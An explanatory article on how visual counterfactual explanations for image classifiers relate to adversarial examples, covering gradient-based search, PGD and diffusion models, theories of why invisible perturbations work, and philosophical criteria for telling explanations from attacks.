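# Telling semantic edits from adversarial perturbations in visual counterfactual explanations

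## How counterfactual images and adversarial examples come from the same search

A visual counterfactual explanation is an edited copy of an image that shows what would have to change for an image classifier to give a different answer. Suppose a classifier that sorts portraits into "smiling" and "not smiling" labels a photograph "not smiling" but labels two altered copies of it "smiling". In one copy, the corners of the mouth are raised and the teeth show a little. The other copy looks exactly like the original, but nearly every pixel is a shade lighter or darker, a difference someone could find only by subtracting one file from the other.

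The copy with the raised mouth is a counterfactual image, an edited version of the input that the classifier assigns to a chosen target class and that is offered as an explanation. It shows that this classifier responds to the mouth. If the edit had changed the lipstick or the studio backdrop instead, it would have shown that the classifier responds to those, which is less reassuring. The copy that looks unchanged is an adversarial example, an input altered so that the classifier's answer flips although nothing a person would count as relevant has changed. It shows little more than that the answer was easy to flip. The standard recipe for making counterfactual images also makes adversarial examples, and on photographs it tends to make them first.

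### The objective

The recipe comes from a paper about data-protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wanted a way to explain automated decisions to the people on the receiving end without having to explain the inside of the model. Their example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and with £45,000 the answer would have been yes. Behind this lies an idea from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which things turn out differently. As a search over possible inputs it reads:

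minimise over x′: distance(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), y′)

Here x is the original input, the photograph as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the candidate replacement. The function f is the target classifier, the model whose decision needs explaining, and y′ is the target answer, "smiling". The loss measures how far the classifier's answer on x′ is from y′. Wachter and colleagues used the squared difference, (f(x′) − y′)². For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the target class. A probability of 0.02 for "smiling" gives a loss of about 3.9, and 0.98 gives a loss of about 0.02.

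The distance term penalises every departure from the original, and λ sets the balance between this penalty and the loss. If λ is very small, leaving the photograph unchanged minimises the objective, even though this does not reduce the loss. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the classifier's output is close enough to y′. The search uses the same optimisers as training, but it adjusts the image instead of the network's weights, which stay fixed throughout.

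The results depend heavily on the choice of distance. One of the paper's tests uses a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. With plain squared distance, the search proposed students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. These values satisfy the formula, but no such student exists. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by forcing race to be 0 or 1. For the distance, they recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature normally varies, because this tends to alter only a few features. With three features, a reader can notice impossible values and correct them. This is much harder with a photograph, which has many thousands of features, none of which means anything on its own.

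Even so, *Counterfactual Training* (2026) still gives the formula as the typical way to generate counterfactuals. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the same sum for images, then describes how it can turn into an adversarial attack.

### Following the gradient

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, three per pixel, so trying out combinations is hopeless. The search uses the gradient instead. For each pixel value, the gradient states how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly while all the others stayed put. Backpropagation, the procedure by which engineers train neural networks, computes all 196,608 of these numbers in one backward pass. The search then shifts every value a little in whichever direction lowers the total, computes the gradient afresh at the new image,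 and carries on:

x′ ← x′ − η · ∇[distance(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), y′)]

where η is a small step size. It stops when the classifier says "smiling".

Now take the attacker's side. In a targeted attack, someone wants the classifier to give one particular wrong answer, and wants nobody to notice the change. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states the task as minimising loss(f(x′), y′) on the condition that no pixel value moves by more than a small amount ε and that the result is still a valid image. The quickest way to do it takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each component of the gradient and moved every pixel value by the full ε:

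x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ loss(f(x), y′))

An untargeted attack adds the gradient of the loss for the correct class to the image, which moves the image away from that class but not toward any particular wrong one. An imperceptible change of this kind switched the output of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon".

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step with a correction after each round. It starts at the original image or at a random point very near it. It computes the gradient of the loss, moves every pixel value by a small amount α against the sign of its component, and then projects: any value that has strayed more than ε from where it began goes back to the edge of its permitted range. In symbols,

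x′ ← Π(x′ − α · sign(∇ loss(f(x′), y′)))

with Π for the projection. If ε is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which is very hard to see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the untargeted form from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended in many different places, far apart by the standards of the tiny region they had to search, and yet with very similar losses. So around an ordinary image there are a great many adversarial examples of about the same strength, and a gradient search hardly depends on luck to find one.

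Both searches lower the loss for y′ while keeping x′ near x. Wachter's formula adds a penalty that grows with distance, whereas PGD sets a maximum distance. Wachter and colleagues had remarked that an adversarial perturbation is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name", and *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a single objective for the two.

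A little algebra makes the kinship exact in one simple case. Very close to x, a classifier's score behaves almost linearly: a change δ raises it by w·δ, where w is the gradient of the score. Let m be the rise needed to reach the target. Wachter's objective, with squared distance and squared loss, then asks for the δ that minimises ‖δ‖² + λ(w·δ − m)², and the solution is

δ = m · w / (‖w‖² + 1/λ)

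For every λ, the change points along w. With a finite λ it falls slightly short of the target, but the shortfall vanishes as λ grows, giving δ = m·w/‖w‖². DeepFool, an attack designed to find the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision, takes the same step. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that, with matching settings, Wachter's method, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack arrive at the same point. Their experiments used tabular lending and criminal-justice data, and the result relies on the linear approximation, so it applies best to inputs close to the decision boundary. The same algebra applies to pixels, however, and for an ordinarily trained image classifier w looks mostly like static, so the change does too.

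The overlap is also practical. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) makes counterfactual images of faces by running PGD itself through a diffusion model placed in front of the classifier, for 50 steps and with no cap on the change.

### What a counterfactual image has to satisfy

If the search is the same, the difference between counterfactual images and adversarial examples has to come from what people require of the result. Researchers broadly agree on what a counterfactual image requires. It must change the classifier's answer, a property called validity and measured by the flip rate, which is the share of attempted counterfactuals that the target classifier assigns to the target class. It should stay close to the original and change few things, and it must look real. Jeanneret and colleagues explain that realism matters because, if the edit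 leaves an odd artefact, nobody can tell whether the classifier reacted to what the edit added or to the artefact. They also want a method to be able to produce several different explanations for one image, but this requirement applies to the method rather than to a single counterfactual image.

Both altered faces flip the answer, but the adversarial one is usually much closer to the original. Lifting the corners of a mouth changes many pixels by a lot, while the invisible edit barely changes each one. A search that minimises pixel distance is therefore working as specified when it returns the invisible edit. *LeapFactual* (2025) also warns that too much emphasis on similarity can yield adversarial examples.

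Requiring few changes is of limited help, because the number of changes depends on whether one counts pixels or visible features. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a viewer sees dimmer lighting as one simple change, but it alters every pixel in the file, so a penalty on the number of altered pixels would rule it out. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, consider a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to unrelated pixels would be enough to move it across the border, but Bender and colleagues prefer a clear change to the mouth and nothing else, even though the total change is larger.

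Wachter's objective has no term for realism. Wachter and colleagues recognized this omission and suggested informally that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". They thought counterfactuals could not be relied on to explain images until someone could describe that space better. Researchers disagree about whether realism is what separates counterfactual images from adversarial ones; Freiesleben instead looks to the true label and to how strictly one requires closeness.

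The image manifold is the thin set of realistic images within the space of all pixel arrays. Choosing 196,608 pixel values at random produces static. The generative models that Goldwasser and Hooker discuss give a rough idea of how thin the set is. The StyleGAN family of image generators describes a picture with 512 numbers at one stage of its default design, and their own model of handwritten digits compresses 784 pixels into 64 numbers. Designers chose these sizes, so they don't measure the manifold's dimension exactly, but they are much smaller than the pixel counts. From any photograph, comparatively few independent directions lead to other realistic photographs, such as ones with the head turned or the light lower. These directions are called on-manifold. The rest are off-manifold, and a search free to move in pixel space has far more of them to choose from.

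Bender and colleagues accordingly write the search with one more condition:

minimise distance(x, x′), provided that f assigns x′ to the target class and x′ lies on the image manifold

No one has a formula for the manifold, though, so in practice the condition depends on a model that has learned from many real images what such images look like. Even a perfect model of the manifold would not eliminate the problem, since Bender and colleagues warn that a classifier can have spurious quirks on realistic images too.

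### Diffusion models

Earlier work used other kinds of generative model as the stand-in. Much of the recent work uses a diffusion model, which learns to undo noise. Take a clean image x_0 and mix it with random noise ε, drawn independently for every pixel value from a normal distribution (this ε has nothing to do with the attacker's limit above):

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

The index t is the noise level, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last. For example, when ᾱ_t is 0.64, x_t is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A network ε_θ predicts the added noise from x_t and t, and training minimizes the squared error of this prediction.

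Anyone who has a guess at the noise can solve the mixing formula for the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is the one-step estimate. A network used this way is called a denoiser because it estimates the clean image from a noisy one. Under heavy noise, many different faces could lie behind the same x_t, and a network trained on squared error outputs something like their average, so the estimate is blurred. It is still useful because an ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, and its output is more meaningful for x̂_0 than for x_t. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) feeds the classifier this estimate for that reason.

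To get a sharp picture, a diffusion model works its way down through the noise levels, removing a little noise at a time:

x_{t−1} = (1/√(1−β_t)) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

Here β_t is the small share of noise assigned to step t, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1−β) up to that step. The last term adds a small amount of fresh random noise z, scaled by σ_t. At each step the network makes a new estimate from a slightly cleaner image, and vague shapes gradually become specific eyes and a specific mouth. If the process starts from pure noise, it produces a new face. To make a counterfactual image, one usually adds noise to the photograph only part of the way and denoises from there. The broad layout survives, the model redraws the finer detail, and a faint adversarial pattern has a fair chance of being lost in the noise.

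Diffusion models are useful here because they redraw the image, but that is also why they need care. A model trained on thousands of portraits can draw a convincing smile whether or not the target classifier uses the mouth. If the classifier relies on the background, a truthful counterfactual image has to change the background, and a new smile would mislead viewers. Bender and colleagues say that a poor-looking counterfactual that reveals the features in use is more useful than a good-looking one that does not. The search must therefore be steered away from invisible edits and towards ones a person can interpret, while the result still explains the original classifier.

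## Why an ordinary classifier's gradient leads to invisible changes

When a classifier's score is nearly linear around a photograph, the smallest change that flips the answer is along the gradient w. Whether anyone can see that change depends on the direction of w. An example with only two directions shows how w can point toward a change that people can't see.

Moving along the first direction, u, changes the mouth from closed lips to a wide smile. Realistic portraits vary a good deal in this, with a standard deviation of 1 along u. Moving along the second direction, v, strengthens or weakens a faint speckle that covers the whole picture. Realistic portraits hardly vary in the speckle, and their standard deviation along v is 0.01. The two directions are at right angles, and distance along both is the Euclidean length of the change in pixel values, so a pixel-distance penalty is the same for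 a step of 0.3 along either. The two steps look very different to a viewer because the smile concentrates its change around the mouth, while the speckle spreads its change over 196,608 values and moves each by less than a thousandth of a unit.

The target classifier computes the score

s = 1·u + 3·v

and answers "smiling" once s reaches 0. One portrait scores −1, so its score must rise by 1. The gradient is w = (1, 3), its squared length is 1² + 3² = 10, and the shortest step that raises s by 1 is w/10, or (0.1, 0.3).

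| Step that raises s by 1 | Change along u | Change along v | Pixel length | Standard deviations along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortest in pixel length | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 30 |
| Speckle only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33 |
| Smallest in standard deviations | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

A search that minimises pixel distance barely changes the mouth but shifts the speckle by 30 standard deviations, far beyond anything in a real portrait. The speckle accounts for 0.9 of the rise of 1, and the mouth for 0.1.

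But the speckle hardly matters when the classifier sorts real portraits. Across them, 3·v has a standard deviation of only 0.03, compared with 1 for the mouth term. If u and v follow independent bell curves centred on zero, deleting the speckle from every portrait changes about one answer in a hundred. The gradient measures how much the score rises per unit of pixel length, but it doesn't measure how far real images go in that direction.

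Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split the gradient into a part along the image manifold and a part perpendicular to it, then measure the perpendicular part's share of the squared length. With v as the off-manifold direction, the share here is 9/10. They prove that for very small random noise, the same fraction of the score's squared fluctuation comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. A classifier that resists off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient that lies close to the manifold, which is their explanation of why robust classifiers have readable gradients.

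In the last row of the table, the step is measured in standard deviations instead of pixel length. The best step then changes almost nothing but the smile, even though the classifier's weights are the same. But nobody knows the right standard deviations for a real photograph, and Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, report misleading directions within the manifold too.

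### How small pixel changes add up

In the example, a single weight of 3 makes the speckle attractive. A real classifier doesn't need a large weight on any pixel. In the one-step sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, every change of ε pushes the score the same way. If the score is linear with weight w_i on pixel value i, the total rise is

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|)

where d is the number of pixel values.

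Suppose each of the 196,608 weights has size 0.0001 per brightness level. Moving one value by two levels changes the score by only 0.0002, but moving every value by two levels in the direction that increases the score raises it by about 39. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically changes by only about 0.09. Camera noise of the same strength therefore doesn't change the classifier's answer, while the chosen pattern does. The ratio between the two score changes is the square root of the number of values, d. It is about 443 here and grows with the resolution of the image.

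With the same weights, adding a smile raises the score less than the invisible edit does. If the smile changes 5,400 values around the mouth by 50 levels each, and we generously assume that every change raises the score, the total rise is 27. The smile edit is also about four times as long, with a length of about 3,670 compared with about 890 for the invisible edit.

Small weights can have a large joint effect because their contributions add up. One explanation for why a trained classifier has such weights on patterns that nobody can see is that training never removed them.

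### Weights that the data leave alone

If training images do not vary along some direction, the classifier's weight in that direction has no effect on its training loss. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out what follows from this in a small network. Its output is

N(x) = Σ a_i · max(0, r_i·x)

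summed over n hidden neurons. The vector r_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i, which start out random, and a_i is its outgoing weight, fixed at plus or minus 1/√n. Training adjusts only the incoming weights. All the training images lie in a flat subspace of the d-dimensional pixel space, and ℓ directions are perpendicular to it.

A training step on image x adds a multiple of x to r_i if the neuron is active (r_i·x > 0) and otherwise leaves r_i unchanged. Every update therefore lies in the subspace that contains the data, so the part of r_i perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

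The gradient with respect to the image is the sum of a_i·r_i over the active neurons, so it includes that leftover part. Under the usual initialisation, each component of r_i has variance 1/d, so the perpendicular part of r_i has a squared length of about ℓ/d. With k active neurons and a factor of 1/n from the outgoing weights, the off-manifold part of the gradient has a squared length of about kℓ/(nd). Melamed and colleagues prove that the squared length is at least half this value, except with a probability below e^(−ℓ/16).

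For images of 784 values that fill only 28 dimensions, with half the neurons active, the off-manifold gradient has a length of about 0.7. If the pixel values are around 1 in size, the whole image has a length of about 28, yet by a linear estimate a perturbation of length 1.4 is enough to change the output by 1. The training images contain no evidence that the output should change in that direction.

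A large gradient does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists, because neurons can switch on or off as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues prove existence in a separate theorem by constructing a single off-manifold direction that flips the classifier's answer for any image in the subspace, with only the step size depending on the image. The theorem requires far more off-manifold directions than neurons, so for images of 784 values it covers only a handful of hidden neurons. They attribute this limit to their proof technique.

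Their remedies support the diagnosis. Starting with smaller weights leaves less residual weight off the data subspace after training. Weight decay also reduces this residue because it shrinks every weight a little at each training step, whether or not the data affect it. They also tested a three-layer network on handwritten digits compressed to 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights, an attacker needed a larger perturbation off the data subspace, but attacks within the subspace became barely harder.

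The theorems apply to two-layer networks and data in a flat subspace, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Real photographs don't lie exactly in a subspace either. In CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance, and the rest have little variance but not zero. Weights along these low-variance directions still train slowly. In a linear model with uncorrelated directions and squared error, gradient descent moves each weight towards its best value at a rate proportional to the variance along that direction. The variance along v is 0.0001, so the speckle's weight changes 10,000 times more slowly than the mouth's. If the speckle's weight starts at a random value of 3, training may well stop before that value has been removed.

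Even perfect accuracy on real images does not determine how a classifier behaves off the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the optimal classifier compares how probable the image is under each class. Off the manifold, all those probabilities are zero, so the comparison becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Patterns that predict the class

On this account, the weight the classifier gives the speckle is a meaningless leftover. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that many invisible patterns are real evidence about the class, which classifiers pick up because training rewards only accuracy.

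Their definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ above zero, so that it goes with the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays at or above some γ > 0 even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image and the feature takes the value f(x + δ).
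- It is useful but non-robust if it goes with the label on clean images but a permitted perturbation can turn the correlation around.

A perturbation of length 0.1 can shift u by a tenth of a standard deviation or v by ten standard deviations, so the attacker can reverse any association between v and smiling.

A classifier can weight such a feature heavily, even though the classes barely differ in it, if its variance within each class is smaller still. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, for which the best rule is the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the directions are uncorrelated, the weight on each is its class mean divided by its variance. If the mouth and the speckle have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 within each class, a weight of 3 on the speckle is the best possible when its class means lie 0.0003 either side of zero,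 which is 3% of its standard deviation. The speckle alone would then sort only about 51% of portraits correctly, but its weight would still be larger than the mouth's.

Suppose instead that the speckle predicted smiling as well as the mouth did, with class means one standard deviation either side of zero. Its best weight would be 100, and the shortest step would be only 0.01 long, nearly all of it along v. That change would be invisible, but a check for unrealistic images would not flag it, because 0.01 is one standard deviation along v and so is ordinary for a real portrait.

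Many weak features can also be combined into an accurate classifier, even if each one is barely better than chance. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a toy model. The label y is +1 or −1, and one robust feature, x_1, equals it with probability 0.95. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of each weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. Their average has mean 0.03·y and standard deviation 0.01, so a classifier that ignores x_1 and uses only the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x_1.

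An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves that average to −0.03·y, and accuracy drops below 1%. Each shift is only 6% of a standard deviation, so no single feature looks unusual, but together the shifted features have the same distribution as those of the other class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off in this model. If x_1 matches the label 95% of the time, any classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under the attack. More training data would not help, because the weak features really do predict the class.

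### Two experiments on photographs

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain patterns like this by changing the training images and leaving the training procedure alone. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they picked another training image at random as a starting point. They adjusted its pixels until its activations in the last hidden layer of a robust classifier matched those of the original, then gave the result the original's label. Patterns that the robust classifier does not respond to come from the random starting image, so they have no systematic link to the label. As a control, they rebuilt the images in the same way using an ordinary classifier. They then trained new classifiers on the rebuilt images and measured accuracy on the untouched test images, with and without attacks. The attack limits are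 given as the overall length of the pixel change, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, robust training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust classifier, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary classifier, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

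A classifier trained in the ordinary way on images rebuilt from the robust classifier was partly robust, so vulnerability depends on the patterns in the training images as well as the training method.

In the other experiment, they kept only the non-robust features. They chose a new class t for each image, perturbed the image by a length of at most 0.5 until an ordinary classifier classified it as t, and changed its label to t. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with many dogs labelled "cat" or "ship". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

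With t chosen at random, the classifier got 63.3% right, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Accuracy was 87.9% on a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, grouped into nine animal classes. When t is random, however, a perturbation towards t may add a little visible evidence for t, just as the shortest step in the running example moves the mouth by 0.1. Gabriel Goh, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that this evidence could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

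Their other version closes the loophole by making t depend on the true class, so that every image of one class receives the label of the next. The visible features in the training set now indicate the wrong class, and a classifier that learned them would fail on the test photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur with the class in ordinary photographs.

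The definitions alone could not have shown that the fragile part of a feature carries information. In the running example, suppose the speckle is unrelated to smiling and the classes centre on 1 and −1 along u. The score u + 3v still correlates with the label because of the mouth, and a perturbation of length 0.32 can still reverse it. The score therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though its fragile part is pure noise. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and address it with the relabelled images. If the fragile part were only noise, a classifier trained on those images would not work on clean photographs.

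### Bugs as well as features

The relabelling experiment shows only that some adversarial perturbations carry evidence. Ilyas and colleagues report a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who in 2019 constructed perturbations that fool a given classifier but do not transfer to other classifiers. A classifier trained on those perturbations did not learn to recognise ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They add that the result fits their explanation of transfer, in which a perturbation fools separately trained classifiers because they have learned the same fragile patterns.

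Transfer between networks is probably the best evidence of which adversarial examples each account explains. Leftover weights come from each network's own random start, and two random directions in a space of many thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A perturbation that exploits one network's leftover weights should therefore have little effect on another network. Since many adversarial examples transfer, leftover weights cannot explain them all. Nakkiran's examples are what we would expect if leftover weights, or something else specific to each network, explain some of them. The two accounts are compatible, and a single gradient can contain both kinds of direction.

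In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether even the transferable patterns count as features. A meaningless mark stamped on every image of one class can predict the label, so predicting labels is weak evidence that a pattern is a real feature. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from an ordinary classifier, following the recipe of Ilyas and colleagues, and used them to train networks to match different croppings of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise as a diffusion model does. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and measured the ratio of its accuracy to the accuracy from original images. The lowest ratio across these tasks and ordinary classification was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust features. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network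 designs trained to classify, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when the design was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They also found that the images rebuilt from robust classifiers give less protection than previously thought. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels, accuracy was 14.35% under projected gradient descent and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of attacks. This weakens the evidence from the rebuilt images but does not affect the relabelling result.

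Their finding matters less for explanation than the title suggests. Most target classifiers learned from labels, which is the setting where the patterns work. If such a classifier depends on a speckle, it still does so even if the speckle would be useless to a diffusion model. But the finding does make the speckle look less like a hidden property of smiling faces and more like a by-product of learning to classify them.

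*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues the opposite, attributing the strangeness of these features to human limits. People may lack the acuity to notice fine patterns spread across a whole image, or the ability to make sense of them. The paper also describes a study in which people chose which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did better than chance for most of the images, so some adversarial images are not entirely meaningless to people.

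More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that the cause lies inside the network, in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates the features that overlap with it. On ordinary images, few features are active at once and the network can suppress the spill-over. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their effects on a target feature add up just as small pixel changes do in the pixel sum. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target rises by 1.

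Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then recover them. Making the features rarer in the data increased their overlap and generally made the networks more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dipped where the network had packed features into opposite pairs. Robust training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could only estimate the overlap. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, and found that robust versions of ResNet18 were easier to rewrite this way. At the last of the four stages they examined, clean images activated about 126 of these features on average, while images attacked with projected gradient descent activated about 351.

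This proposal would also explain the relabelling result, because on this view an adversarial perturbation contains small parts of many useful features, and a new classifier can learn from them. But nobody can yet vary the amount of superposition in a real classifier and measure the effect on its robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

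### Noise to remove or evidence to report

The accounts imply opposite ways to make a counterfactual image. If the speckle's weight is a leftover, the search should avoid v. The edit then becomes a smile of length 1, which describes how the classifier sorts about 99 in 100 real portraits, so avoiding v leaves out very little about the classifier. Much the same holds if the perturbation works through superposition, because the network mostly suppresses the interference that the attacker exploits when it processes ordinary images.

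In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, the same treatment gives a false explanation. The averaging classifier puts no weight on x_1, so no change to x_1 can flip its prediction. If x_1 were a smile, a counterfactual image with a new smile would point to a feature that the classifier does not use. The accurate explanation is a shift in 10,000 weak features, which a person looking at the image would not see.

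Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as classifiers depend on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. Methods that favor readable explanations hide some of the patterns the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue for changing how the classifier is trained, not only how it is explained. Their conclusion is probably too strong for a classifier that uses both robust and non-robust features. If a classifier uses the mouth and some speckle, an explanation can faithfully report its use of the mouth, as long as the explanation isn't presented as complete.

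How much the visible part leaves out depends on the classifier and can't be determined from the gradient alone, because a weight of 3 on the speckle could come from a random start or from a real difference between the classes. Testing the classifier on clean images can help. In the running example, removing the speckle from real portraits changes about 1% of the answers, whereas removing the weak features from the toy model removes all the information the averaging classifier uses. The test is harder to carry out on photographs because someone must first separate the speckle from the rest of the picture.

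## What separates an explanation from an adversarial example, and what makes it faithful

Most people would call the raised mouth an explanation and the speckle an attack, but it is harder to state a rule that sorts them this way. Suppose a photo agency supplied most of the smiling portraits in the training set and stamped a watermark in the corner of each one. The classifier came to rely on the watermark, so adding it to an unsmiling portrait changes the prediction to "smiling". This edit fits the usual description of an adversarial example, because a watermark has nothing to do with smiling. But anyone can see the edit, and the developers could learn from it what is wrong with their classifier. A useful rule should count the watermark edit as an explanation and exclude the speckle.

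### Distance and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations because attackers use an unsuitable distance measure, one that favours small changes to many values, and because the images they produce do not describe possible worlds. Browne and Swift (2020) reject both reasons in *Semantics and explanation*.

On distance, they cite an attack by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel. This is the sparsest possible change, and viewers can see it, but for most images it was enough to produce at least one wrong class. The pixel weights from the previous section show how a sparse distance can fail. Suppose the distance adds up the absolute changes, and each weight is about 0.0001 per brightness level. Raising the score by 1 then takes about 10,000 levels of change, however they are spread across the image. If some weights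 are slightly larger than the rest, the edit with the smallest distance changes the values with those weights as far as possible before changing any others. A mid-grey value can move about 127 levels, so roughly 80 of the 196,608 values are enough. A viewer can see the resulting scatter of coloured dots but can't interpret it. The watermark is compact too, so a preference for sparse changes doesn't separate it from the dots.

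Browne and Swift respond to the objection that adversarial images do not depict possible worlds by pointing out that some attacks still work after someone prints the image and photographs it with a cheap camera. They also find it odd to call manipulated images impossible when people see so many of them, although they grant that noise with these exact properties is very unlikely to arise by chance. Their reply is more convincing about security than about explanation. If an attacker can produce such a photograph, developers should guard against it, but it may still reveal very little about how the classifier sorts ordinary portraits.

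The possible-worlds rule has a different weakness. It accepts the watermark edit, as it should, but it also accepts some invisible edits. If the speckle predicts smiling as well as the mouth does, an invisible edit can flip the classifier's answer and leave the portrait as ordinary as it was. Freiesleben likewise suspects that many adversarial images are realistic ones that the training set didn't cover.

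### What the change means to people

Browne and Swift think the difference lies in whether the changed quantities mean anything to people. The loan example works because applicants already understand income. A counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on race also explains the decision, even though it gives people a reason to disregard the result. Single pixel values have no such meaning, so the same computation on pixels produces changes that nobody can put into words. Browne and Swift conclude that an explanation requires semantics, by which they mean a reliable link to human concepts. For example, a unit inside a network means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity correlates with the presence of whiskers.

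This rule gives the right answer in both test cases, since people can name a watermark but not a speckle. Freiesleben objects that meaningful inputs can also be used for attacks. He imagines a bank whose system has learned that applicants with more pets tend to repay, so an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Every feature on her form has a plain meaning. He adds that some methods produce readable counterfactual images without first extracting human concepts from the network. He agrees that the difference is semantic in some sense, but he doesn't think it comes from the kind of input.

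His objection is less damaging if the rule applies to the whole edit, because an edit can have a meaning even when no single pixel does. A bigger problem is that the meaningful part of an edit may not be what flipped the answer. In the running example, suppose an edit moves the mouth by 0.4 and the speckle by 0.2. The score rises by 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1, which is just enough to flip the answer. A viewer sees a slight smile and assumes it caused the flip, but the mouth alone would have left the score at −0.6.

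### The true label and the size of the change

Freiesleben draws the line with the true label, the one a human expert would give. For a classifier f, an image x and a chosen distance, he defines two kinds of input:

- A counterfactual is an input as close to x as possible among those for which f gives a different answer.
- An adversarial is an input within some distance ε of x for which f gives a different answer, and that answer is wrong.

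To show that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples, he imagines a digit classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn as a similar-looking 9, but no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it. The training images of real image classifiers cover so little of pixel space that a nearby input with a different answer is likely to be one the classifier gets wrong.

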